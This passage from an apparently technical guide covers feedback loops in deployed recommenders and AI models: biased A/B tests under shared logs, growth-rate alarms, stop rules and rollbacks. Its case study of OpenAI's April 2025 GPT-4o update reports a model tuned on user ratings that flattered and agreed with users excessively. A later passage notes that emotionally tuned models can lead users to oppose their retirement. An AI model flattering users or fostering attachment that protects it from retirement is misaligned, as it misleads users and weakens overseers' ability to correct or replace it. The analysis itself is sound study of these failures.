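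The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, leaves the wording of Article 15 unchanged, but two of its provisions bear on that article. The Commission may limit requirements, including Article 15, for AI in regulated products where product law protects people at least as well, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. A new Article 4a lets operators process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when they strictly need it to detect and correct certain biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This permission also covers systems that are not high-risk, and it does not require operators to look for bias.

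The sentence on feedback loops covers systems that "continue to learn", so it seems to exclude loops in which the model's weights are frozen. However, the paragraph's general duty of resilience does mention errors that arise from interaction with people and other systems. The sentence also doesn't settle whether a model "continues to learn" if its operator replaces it every month with a retrained version. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one source of distribution shift, alongside others such as a hospital's new X-ray machine. On that reading, the cause of the shift matters more than the retraining schedule, so a careful operator would assume that monthly retraining counts.

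## Reading a live test and deciding when to stop

In the toy feed, steep ranking is tested on 5 percent of users for a year, with the appeal gap in shared state. Category A's share is at first 2 percentage points higher in the steep feed than in the flat one. A year later the difference is 1.6 points, although the same policy would fill nearly the whole feed with A if it were rolled out to all users.

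An A/B test randomly assigns users to an old policy (the control arm) or a new one (the treatment arm) and compares the averages. In this example, it correctly measures how the two policies differ when both have the same audience, creators and popularity counts. But the loop works by changing these conditions for both arms, so its effect mostly cancels out of the comparison.

### When both arms learn from one log

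Even a test of two ordinary prediction models has this problem. In *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, Jeunen (2023) points out that the competing models typically learn from pooled data, so there is no guarantee that one arm doesn't affect the other. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Cong and colleagues (2025) call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* and describe looking for it in a live experiment on a recommender with millions of users.

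The new policy in that experiment recommended more recently published content. The platform assigned whole countries to the two policies, with 25 percent in the treatment arm. People mostly watch the same things as others in their country, so assigning by country keeps most of the two policies' data separate, but some still crosses borders. For each country, Brennan and colleagues measured how much its users' viewing overlapped with that of treated countries.

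Control countries with more overlap shifted further towards recent content, although their algorithm had not changed. Brennan and colleagues think treated users generated data on which new items were good, and the shared model then recommended those items to similar users elsewhere. This made the control arm more like the treatment arm, so the measured effect was too small.

They caution that this before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous, because countries with similar tastes might have changed in similar ways for some other reason, such as a popular new release. However, overlap made almost no difference among the treated countries, where such a release should also have had an effect.

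A small trial can mislead for reasons other than contamination through the log. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a thumbnail redesign that looked neutral in tests before each of two launch phases and positive afterwards, possibly because creators had adapted their images to it. Changes to ranking formulas also did better after launch than before. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and other things may have changed between the two measurements. They worry that companies will reject good policies, but delayed adaptation can also hide harm, since spammers too adapt only when it is worth their effort.

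### How the worse algorithm can win

In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang prove that a test can pick the wrong winner, which may matter more to an operator than an error in the size of the effect.

The example is a platform that recommends cleaning companies of unknown quality. At each step two users arrive, and each algorithm recommends a company to one of them. Both ratings go into a shared log, which both algorithms use from then on. The measure of performance is *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always recommending the best company.

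The *greedy* algorithm recommends whichever company has the highest average rating so far. Suppose there are two companies, as in the paper's simulations, and the good one satisfies 80 percent of users while the bad one satisfies 20 percent. Greedy first tries each once. There is a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the good company disappoints its first user and the bad one pleases its first. The good company's average is then 0, while the bad company's average can fall but never reach 0. If greedy runs alone, it will then recommend the bad company forever, with an average regret of 0.6 per user. Its expected regret is therefore at least 0.024 per user, or 24,000 after a million users.

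A well-tuned exploring algorithm also mostly recommends the company that looks best, but it sometimes picks another at random, and does so less often as data accumulate. Its regret grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so regret after a million users is only about twice what it was after a thousand.

Suppose the greedy policy and the explorer share a log. The explorer keeps trying the good company, most of those users are satisfied, and the company's average rises above the bad one's. The greedy policy then switches to the good company. It benefits from exploration without ever recommending the company with the lower average.

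| Algorithm | Regret when running alone | Regret when sharing a log |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Grows in proportion to time | Stays below a constant |
| Well-tuned explorer | Grows with the logarithm of time | Grows with the logarithm of time |

Greedy therefore wins the test by a margin that slowly grows, although it would lose by a far larger margin if it ran alone. The proof requires the other algorithm to try the best company more than (4/Δ²) log T times in T steps, with high probability, where Δ is the difference in quality between the best company and the next. For Δ = 0.6 and a million steps, that is only about 150 times.

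An algorithm that explores too much doesn't cause this reversal. Li, Wang and Wang study a family of explorers whose regret grows as T^α, where a larger α means more exploration. When two of them share a log, the one with the larger α still does worse, because its losses come from its own unnecessary trials, which the other's data don't prevent.

The typical production recommender, which ranks items by predicted engagement, is closer to a greedy algorithm than to one that explores too much. A new version that drops exploration is therefore a likely candidate for a false win. The theorems assume that all users have the same tastes and that exposure doesn't change them. They cover feedback loops that run through shared training data, but not loops that work by changing the users themselves.

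### Checking the winner as traffic grows

Li, Wang and Wang propose a check that uses the stages of an ordinary rollout. If the new policy looks better in a 50–50 test, the average outcome over *all* users should rise as a larger share of them gets the new policy. If that average drops from one stage to the next, the operator should distrust the 50–50 comparison.

When greedy is tested against an explorer, total regret is low at p = 0, where the explorer runs alone, and high at p = 1, where greedy runs alone. Total regret must therefore rise somewhere in between, even if greedy looks better than the explorer at every stage. For pairs of explorers from the same family, the paper shows that total regret grows with the traffic given to the worse one, so the check gives no warning.

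In a simulation of a greedy policy against an exploring one, however, the rise came only when the greedy policy had about 96 percent of the traffic. Until then, the few users left on the exploring policy supplied enough data for everyone. An operator who ramps to 50 percent, sees no warning and then switches completely will miss the rise. The test therefore has to include the final step, and it may be worth leaving a few percent of traffic on the exploring policy permanently.

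The check also compares different weeks, so a holiday could produce a false warning or hide a real one. Running different shares in different countries at the same time would reduce that problem. Each stage also has to last long enough to reveal a growing gap. In the toy feed, a gap in shared state takes about 12 weeks to double at a 25 percent share.

### Keeping the arms apart

Brennan and colleagues draw a useful line between two kinds of feedback. A loop within one algorithm is part of that algorithm's effect, so a test should measure it. A loop between the two algorithms is an error, so a test should block it. The available designs block different paths:

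| Design | Training data | Supply of content | User state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| A separate log for each arm | Separate | Shared | Separate |
| Weighted training | Nearly separate | Shared | Separate |
| Whole countries or other clusters | Partly separate | Partly separate | Separate |
| Users and creators both split | Separate | Separate | Separate |
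| Switchback (policies take turns) | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over |

Keeping a separate log for each arm is the obvious remedy, but each model then learns from less data, especially the one in the smaller arm. This can create a new bias in favour of the larger arm. One solution is to compare two arms of equal size and leave the remaining users out of the comparison.

*Weighted training* tries to avoid wasting data. Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, trains a classifier to estimate the probability π(x) that a record with features x came from the treatment arm. If the treatment arm has a share p of the traffic, the new model then trains on every record with weight

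$$w(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{p}$$

and the old model uses (1 − π(x))/(1 − p). Suppose that in a 50–50 test the new policy shows long videos 60 percent of the time and the old one 40 percent. Long videos make up half of the pooled log, and 60 percent of those records come from the new policy. Their weight is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so they count for 60 percent of the new model's training data, as they would if it had trained on its own log.

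Si simulated tests with 1.28 million users each, repeating every setting 100 times. One outcome was the share of short videos in the feed:

| Method | Average error, 50% treated | Average error, 20% treated | False positives with identical arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled log | 1.8 points | 1.7 points | 4% |
| Both models frozen | 1.1 points | 1.3 points | 6% |
| Separate logs | −0.3 points | −1.9 points | 94% |
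| Weighted training | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 45% |

The last column should be about 5 percent, but with separate logs, two copies of the *same* system nearly always looked significantly different. All users in one arm share one model, and feedback can make the two models drift apart by chance. The usual significance test treats the users as independent, so it underestimates the error. Weighted training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and the operator still has to train two models. Freezing both models stops them from contaminating each other, but it also stops the retraining loop the test was meant to measure.

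A live comparison by the South Korean advertising company Dable shows how large the distortion might be. In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) first let a new bidding model serve all of one advertiser's traffic on one ad exchange for two days, which gave them a reference version free of interference. They then collected a mixed log for two days, trained four versions on different parts of it, and ran these alongside the reference for three days. The reference's cost per click was 19.58 in local currency, compared with 9.73 for the version trained on the pooled log and 10.74 for the one trained on separate data. A third version, which used the old model's records only where the new model would have bid at least as much, had a cost per click of 20.02.

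Anyone without the reference would have taken the halved price for a success. But the 95 percent intervals overlap, running from 13 to 32 for the reference and from 6 to 20 for the pooled version, and three days of data from one advertiser aren't enough to show which method is best. Running the candidate alone for a while to get a reference is still worth copying where the operator can accept the risk.

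Splitting creators as well as users blocks the most paths but has a considerable drawback. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran identical policies in every arm of a test at Snap and varied only how many creators each arm's viewers could see. Viewers limited to 10 percent of creators spent 12.3 percent less time on new and little-known content than viewers with access to 70 percent, and finished 19 percent fewer of those stories. The loss over the whole feed was about a tenth as large.

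If both arms have equally thin catalogues, most of this loss cancels out of the comparison, but the test then measures the policy with a thinner catalogue than it will have at launch. Shen and colleagues estimate that keeping the loss of viewing time on such content to 5 percent would require 47 percent of all users and creators in each arm, so only one experiment could run at a time.

Country-level tests leave each market's catalogue intact, but there are few countries, so the error margins are wide, and some data still leak across borders. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, clustering users reduced the bias less than separate logs or a split of users and items, but it did not introduce a new bias in the opposite direction.

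### Taking turns and waiting longer

A *switchback* experiment like Lyft's alternates the whole system between policies. This removes interference between users at any one time but lets effects carry over between periods. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the central trade-off between switching frequently, which keeps the two policies balanced over time, and using long periods, which lets the effects of the previous policy fade.

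There is no good compromise for the toy feed. If steep and flat ranking alternate weekly, a small gap in shared state grows by a factor of 1.3 × 0.98 ≈ 1.27 every two weeks. After ten weeks it has more than tripled, and it carries over into flat and steep weeks alike. Waiting for it to fade isn't practical, because it takes about 34 weeks to halve under flat ranking. Switchbacks suit effects that fade within hours, like the positions of Lyft's drivers.

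An operator can test whether a waiting period is too short. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) tests, for a series of period lengths, the hypothesis that no effect lasts longer than that length. The longest rejected length is only a lower bound on how long carry-over lasts, so failing to find carry-over beyond a week doesn't prove that there is none.

A *long-running holdout* keeps some users on the old policy for months after launch. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities concluded about such tests at a workshop. Most industry experiments run for two weeks or less. The experts thought that effects seldom change sign after that, and in an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months in 95 percent of cases.

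The exceptions matter because several concern content quality. Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4 percent more impressions, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was 0.5 percent lower after three weeks but higher than in a holdout group after three months.

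The Netflix figure is therefore only mildly reassuring about slow loops, since two months is too short to catch a reversal like Facebook's. Sigerson and colleagues also note that teams usually stop experiments with very bad early results, so long tests provide less evidence on how harmful effects develop.

A holdout also takes engineering work and keeps some users from getting an improvement. If it shares training data and creators with everyone else, it measures the loop in user state but misses the loop in shared state, which changes the holdout too. An operator therefore needs a record of how the whole system changes over time, as well as a comparison of arms.

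### What to monitor

The monitor should track total traffic as well as each arm, because a loop in shared state affects both. Concentration of exposure is the most direct measure of over-exposure. Zheng and Zhao suggest checking which items gained exposure as the rollout grew, and whether views shifted towards already popular items. Barlacchi and colleagues likewise argue for tracking such trends instead of comparing static levels.

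Action rates show how often the policy takes each available action, including asking a question or doing nothing, so they reveal changes such as Composer's falling edit rate. A live test should also track the share of outcomes that are never observed, such as tool calls that the pipeline discarded or sessions that ended without a response.

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

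$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where p_i is the probability of action i. It equals 1 for an even choice between two actions and 0 when the policy always takes the same one. Engineers often watch for a collapse in entropy, but for an almost even feed it reacts late. In the steep toy feed at full rollout, entropy falls only from 0.998 to 0.976 in the first five weeks, while the appeal gap more than triples. The log-odds of showing A, ln(p_A/(1 − p_A)), are a better choice here, since they are proportional to the gap.

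Entropy can also rise for bad reasons. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained language-model agents on text-based household tasks and simulated online shopping. Entropy first fell, then repeatedly shot up and fell again. During the surges, the agents repeated sentences and chose product attributes that did not appear on the page. These training runs had no live users, but an agent that retrains on deployment data could behave similarly. An entropy alarm should therefore have both an upper and a lower limit.

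### Estimating the gain from six weeks of data

An alarm on the level of a measure is simple and necessary, but it sounds late when a loop is growing. Suppose steep ranking has reached a 50 percent share, where the gain in shared state is 1.14, and the alarm is set to sound when A exceeds 60 percent of the steep feed. If A starts at 52.5 percent, the alarm sounds after 11 weeks. An alarm on the growth rate can sound sooner.

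If a deviation x_t grows by a factor g each week, its logarithm follows a straight line:

$$\ln x_t = \ln x_0 + t\,\ln g$$

The slope of the line is therefore an estimate of ln g. Let x be A's share of the steep feed above one half, in percentage points, and suppose the operator measures it with some noise:

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra exposure of A (points) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
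| Natural logarithm | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.46 | 1.61 |

The weeks' distances from their midpoint are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The products of each logarithm and its distance sum to 2.25, and the squared distances sum to 17.5. The slope is 2.25/17.5 = 0.129, so the estimated gain is e^0.129 ≈ 1.14.

The points scatter around the line by about 0.10, or roughly 10 percent of the deviation. Dividing 0.10 by √17.5 gives a standard error of 0.024 for the slope. With so few points, a 95 percent interval runs from 0.063 to 0.195, which corresponds to gains of about 1.07 to 1.21. So after six weeks the operator has good evidence of growth, although A has reached only 55 percent of the steep feed.

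By the straight-line formula for rollout share, a gain of 1.14 at half of the traffic implies 1.3 at full rollout.

This method needs a deviation well above the noise. An error of 0.25 points is 10 percent of a deviation of 2.5 points but half of a deviation of 0.5 points, and the logarithm of a zero or negative deviation is undefined. The standard error also assumes that each week's error is independent, but some chance errors enter the loop and persist, which makes the true uncertainty larger. A football tournament can also make interest in football grow for several weeks without any loop, so it helps to compare the trend with a separate market that still has the old policy.

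### Choosing a stop rule

Waiting for more data makes the estimate more precise but lets the loop grow, and those weeks count towards the delay budget. Suppose the operator fits the line once, with 10 percent noise, and sets the threshold so that a system with a gain of exactly 1 triggers a false alarm 1 percent of the time:

| Weekly readings | Alarm if estimated gain exceeds | Chance of catching a gain of 1.06 | Chance of catching a gain of 1.14 | Growth by then at 1.14 |
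|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.11 | 15% | 73% | 1.5 times |
| 6 | 1.06 | 54% | More than 99% | 1.9 times |
| 8 | 1.04 | 93% | More than 99% | 2.5 times |

Six readings are a reasonable choice if the operator mainly fears a gain of 1.14, and eight if a gain of 1.06 also matters.

Checking every week raises the number of false alarms. If the 52 checks in a year were independent, at least one would give a false alarm in 41 percent of years. Checks on overlapping weeks aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 1 percent. To keep the yearly figure below 5 percent, the operator can raise the threshold for six readings from 1.06 to about 1.08. Each check still detects a gain of 1.14 99 percent of the time, but detects a gain of 1.06 only a quarter of the time.

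*Sequential tests* handle repeated checks more efficiently. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes their use at Netflix in *canary tests*, which give new software to a few users first. The operator can look at the data continuously without exceeding the chosen false-alarm rate, so software can stop a bad release automatically. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops such tests for counts of events, such as errors or successful playbacks, and these tests would also suit action rates. Both methods compare a new version with the current one, so they are good at catching faults that appear in one arm but could miss growth that affects both.

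A growth alarm usually won't go off in a very small trial. At a 5 percent share, the toy feed's gain is 0.996, so the deviation shrinks, but more slowly than under the old policy, whose gain is 0.98. That difference is the useful signal. With the same noise and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the operator would need about 14 weeks for an even chance of detecting it, even if the old gain were known exactly. The lack of an alarm in an early trial therefore doesn't justify skipping the later stages.

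### Who may stop the rollout

Stopping should take less evidence and fewer people than continuing. A false alarm usually costs a few weeks of delay, while a missed loop keeps growing. It makes sense to respond in two steps, with a sensitive alarm that only freezes the rollout share and a stricter one that withdraws the policy:

| Evidence | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain above the first threshold, or a growing share of unobserved outcomes | Hold the rollout share and retraining where they are | Software, at once |
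| Estimated gain above the stricter threshold, or exposure above its fixed limit | Return traffic to the old policy | Software, or any engineer on duty |
| Overall results worsen as the apparent winner gets more traffic | Stop the ramp and repeat the test with separated arms | The person responsible for the experiment |
| A credible pattern of complaints that the measures don't explain | Hold the share and trace the complaints | Any engineer or support lead |
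| A cause found, repaired and tested | Resume at a lower share | Someone outside the team that built the policy |

The operator should write down the thresholds before launch, when nobody yet has a result to defend. The engineer on duty should be able to stop a rollout without a manager's permission or proof of what caused the problem. Good engagement figures should not override an alarm either. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew had done well in its A/B tests.

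## Rolling back, and what a rollback leaves behind

A rollback returns traffic to an earlier policy, but by itself it doesn't reverse the newer policy's effects on users' habits, the logs, or other models trained on those logs. Experimenters call these remaining effects *carry-over*, and they can last much longer than the newer policy did.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI regularly updated it with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April update went wrong. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its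 answers.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and agree with them). Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably pushed the model further in that direction.

The new version did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the version, called HH by staff, beat several other candidates partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and praised users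 extravagantly. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had good test results and only the team's unease against them, and it released HH.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly measured the same thing as the reward. A model that has learned to please people who rate answers will get better ratings whether or not its answers have improved.

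OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once, and one shared a ChatGPT response that described a "soggy cereal cafe" as having potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Most of the delay came before the rollback, while OpenAI was noticing the problem and deciding what to do. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025), free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday, while OpenAI was still restoring it for paying subscribers.

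In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time. That describes one step of a feedback loop, in which training on users' ratings makes the model more agreeable. For the loop to grow, users would also have to approve of the more agreeable answers, and those approvals would have to make the next version more agreeable still. OpenAI did not document such growth over many rounds, and it withdrew HH after a few days.

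### The version that came back

The rollback returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI described its behaviour as more balanced, which was true compared with HH. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

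Two sycophantic versions in a row are only weak evidence of a loop. OpenAI's account doesn't include measurements of sycophancy from one version to the next, and OpenAI added the extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only in HH.

The rollback also left material that the restored model could read or learn from. Some users had saved memories and long conversations from when HH was live, and OpenAI's logs contained their ratings. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Its account of the rollback doesn't cover what happened to these memories and ratings.

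### A boost that ended after a week

The bedtime campaign on a short-video platform provides better evidence of carry-over, because it ended on a known date and had a randomised control group. Boosting clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed raised late-night use by 14.75 percent while the campaign ran. Luo and colleagues then followed 200,000 users, half of them from the treated group, for another eight weeks.

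Calculated week by week, the differences between the treated group and the control group were:

| Weeks after the campaign | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra late-night use (%) | 13.8 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Extra total use (%) | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Not significant | Not significant |

Half of the effect on late-night use disappeared when the boost ended. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the later figures gives a gain of about 0.92 per week, so the remaining effect halved roughly every eight weeks. This estimate is rough because each late-night figure has a standard error of nearly one percentage point.

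Luo and colleagues compared how recommendations and users' responses had shifted across categories, to find out whether the recommender had changed or only the users. Recommendations had moved towards categories related to celebrity entertainment, but the rise in the fraction of recommended videos that users played had no clear link to celebrities. If the clips had only advertised celebrity content, users' responses should have shifted in the same way as the recommendations. Luo and colleagues therefore conclude that the recommender had learned from the responses to the campaign.

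They also expected the recommender to change most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, since those users' history gave some evidence of interest but wasn't conclusive. The estimated increase in celebrity recommendations was largest in the two moderate groups, at 1.1 and 1.7 percent, compared with about zero in the most exposed group and 0.6 percent in the two least exposed. But the differences between groups aren't statistically significant, so this pattern adds little evidence.

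The boost's effects continued after it ended. Luo and colleagues call the mechanism *forced exploration*, and think it revealed preferences people already had instead of creating new ones. The distinction affects what a platform should do afterwards. If the recommender has learned something true, deleting the week's data would bring back an old error. But the campaign was supposed to get people to bed, and a feed that matches their tastes better may keep them up later. Luo and colleagues leave open whether users were better off.

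### How long carry-over lasts

Microsoft has measured carry-over after ordinary experiments on its search engine, Bing. Kohavi et al. (2012) describe a test in which two groups of users got the same version for 7 days, different versions for 47 days, and then the same version again. The difference in visits per user took about three weeks to disappear. In another experiment, a bug gave one group a very bad experience, and those users had still not fully recovered three months later.

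This method works because two groups that currently get the same policy can differ only through chance or their past. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) calls the final phase a *post-period* and reports that it gives repeatable measurements of how users of search ads have changed. But the results come only after the treatment has ended, possibly months after it began. To get results sooner, Google ran a second experiment with the same treatment, but with participants redrawn every day. Comparing them with people who have had the treatment for months shows the effect of long exposure while the test is still running.

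A recommender can stop reflecting a user's old viewing history much sooner than the user's habits change. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), automated accounts built up a partisan viewing history and then changed what they watched. Within about 30 videos, YouTube's sidebar recommendations had lost their partisan slant. Homepage recommendations were less partisan to begin with but adjusted more slowly. Since bots have no tastes, the experiment measures only how fast YouTube's recommendations adjust, not how fast users' habits do.

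### The toy feed after a rollback

In the toy feed, ten rounds of steep ranking raise the appeal gap from 0.05 to about 0.65, and category A's share of the feed reaches 78.5 percent. If the operator then returns to flat ranking, the share drops to 56.4 percent at once. The audience hasn't changed at that point, but flat ranking responds less to the same gap.

| Rounds since the rollback | Appeal gap | A's share under flat ranking | A's share if steep ranking returned |
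|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 56.4% | 78.5% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 55.2% | 74.1% |
| 26 | 0.38 | 53.8% | 68.1% |
| 52 | 0.22 | 52.2% | 61.0% |
| 125 | 0.05 | 50.5% | 52.6% |

The gap takes roughly 125 rounds to return to 0.05, or almost two and a half years if a round is a week. Recovery is slow because flat ranking still favours A a little, which restores most of the gap that fading removes.

The exposure dashboard would look normal on the first day after the rollback, and an alarm set at 60 percent would stop immediately, but neither would show whether the audience had recovered. To track that, the operator needs a measure that doesn't depend on the ranking, such as how people respond to a small random sample of slots split evenly between A and B.

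Relaunching steep ranking soon after the rollback would put the feed back near its old peak. After ten rounds of flat ranking, one round of steep ranking pushes the gap past 0.65 again. After a year of weekly flat rounds, it takes only five steep rounds.

The operator can speed up the recovery by changing what the feed shows:

| Feed after the rollback | Rounds until the gap is back to 0.05 |
|---|---|
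| Flat ranking | About 125 |
| Equal shares of A and B | About 24 |
| 40% A and 60% B | About 5 |

The operator has to end the last option on time. Otherwise, the gap would keep falling to −0.8, and the audience would come to prefer B.

All this assumes the earlier policy has a gain below 1. Suppose the old ranking had been a little steeper, with β = 0.6 and a gain of 1.02. Nobody would have noticed such slow growth before the launch. After the rollback, A's share would fall to about 60 percent and then climb to 83 percent, so the rollback would have slowed the loop without stopping it. Restoring GG carried a similar risk, since a version can look sound mainly because its successor was worse.

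### Why the old policy may do badly now

The operator knows how the old policy performed with its users before the new policy launched. Those results no longer apply after a rollback, because the new policy has changed the users.

In the attention-span model from Dean, Dong and colleagues, halving the quality of the videos eventually cut watch time from 2 to 0.5, because attention also halved. If a rollback to the old policy then restores the original quality, watch time is at first only 1, then rises to 1.5 and 1.75 as attention recovers. A team that judged the rollback by the first measurement might conclude that the old policy had stopped working.

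In a field experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of the social network X to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. After about seven weeks, people who had moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed were more engaged, and their views on policy and current events were somewhat more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. People who had moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed, as in a rollback, showed no comparable change.

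Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Of the users who had moved to the algorithmic feed, 11.7 percent followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0 percent of those who had not. A chronological feed shows posts from whatever accounts the user follows, so turning the algorithm off does not remove the accounts they followed while it was on. The chronological feeds of newly exposed users contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of the comparison group.

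The two effects come from different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may differ from the rest in ways the survey didn't measure, although adjusting for age, education and other characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry. The experiment also didn't move the same users off the chronological feed and then back to it, so it doesn't show how fast an individual recovers.

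Such an asymmetry between applying a cause and removing it is called *hysteresis*. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) illustrates it with the language-learning app Duolingo. If long-time users stop for a week, they keep nearly all of their fluency, and a naive analyst would conclude that the app had taught them nothing. An operator can make the same mistake after a rollback. If users' behaviour doesn't change after the new policy is removed, the policy may have had no effect, or it may have had a lasting one.

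People also build routines around a system, so withdrawing it disrupts them even if the replacement is better. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the protest that followed. About 13 percent described work that depended on GPT-4o, such as prompts adapted to its quirks, and 27 percent described an emotional attachment. The posts came from only 381 accounts using the protest's hashtag, so these percentages can't be applied to users in general. OpenAI brought the model back as an option within days.

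*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. That would be a positive feedback loop, because users' attachment helps keep the policy that produced it in service. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), another study of the protest, adds that updates affect some users and uses much more than others. An average over all users could therefore hide serious problems for a minority.

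### A quick patch or a full rollback

OpenAI used both a prompt patch and a rollback. Willison (2025) compared the system prompts from before and after the Sunday-night patch and found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction for GPT-4o to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording, which many observers had blamed for the model's flattery, was not the cause, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback.

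A patch like this is quick to apply and easy to reverse, and here it reduced the harm during the day or so that the rollback took. But the tendency from training remained in the weights. A patch also creates a third policy, so the operator has to label its logs separately from those of the faulty version and the restored one.

The main danger is that a patch can improve the dashboard while the loop continues. Suppose the operator of the toy feed responds to the gap of 0.65 by capping A at 60 percent instead of restoring flat ranking. A's share immediately falls from 78.5 to 60 percent, but the gap keeps growing towards 0.8. A useful patch has to bring A's share below the level that sustains the current gap, about 58 percent here.

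A full rollback can also be dangerous, particularly if the software around the old version has changed. A costly failure at the trading firm Knight Capital shows this in ordinary software, with no learning involved. On 1 August 2012, seven of its eight servers had new code, and the eighth still had an old function called Power Peg. Varma's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* describes how incoming orders carried a flag that Knight had reused for a new purpose, which set off Power Peg on the eighth server. Knight had since moved the code that counted completed trades, so the server kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

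While looking for the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. That made further orders trigger Power Peg, according to SiliconANGLE (2013). The SEC, the American markets regulator, put the loss at more than $460 million. An old version that once worked well can fail if it reads a flag, counter or data format whose meaning has since changed.

A patch makes sense when harm is happening now, the patch can only restrict what the policy does, and a rollback will follow. If engineers have recently rehearsed the rollback and it takes minutes, they can skip the patch. If nobody knows whether the old version still suits current conditions, switching the function off may be safer than patching or rolling back. For example, a trading firm can stop trading, and a video app can show a simple list of recent uploads.

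### A rollback procedure

1. **Stop serving the policy.** Send its traffic to the earlier version or to a simple fallback, and keep the untouched holdout as it is.
2. **Stop learning.** Pause every training job and live counter that reads the affected logs, including those of other products.
3. **Save a copy** of the weights, counters, prompts and logs as they stand, so that the team can still investigate.
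4. **Restore weights and shared counters** from the same date, and test them together on current inputs before they take all the traffic.
5. **Decide what to do with the logs** from the affected period before any model trains on them.
6. **Counteract the shift in users or content** where there is a good reason to.
7. **Compare with the holdout** until the difference has gone or levelled off.
8. **Set the conditions for a relaunch** in writing.

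The second step is easy to forget, because one team often routes traffic while another trains the models. On a five-hour cycle like Composer's, a rollback that takes 24 hours leaves time for four more updates. Some of the data may also have reached models that are still in training, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

What the operator can restore depends on where the carry-over is:

| Where it remains | What removes it | How soon |
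|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Restoring an earlier copy | At once |
| Popularity counts | Restoring or recalculating them | At once |
| Training logs | Dropping, reweighting or relabelling records | At the next retraining |
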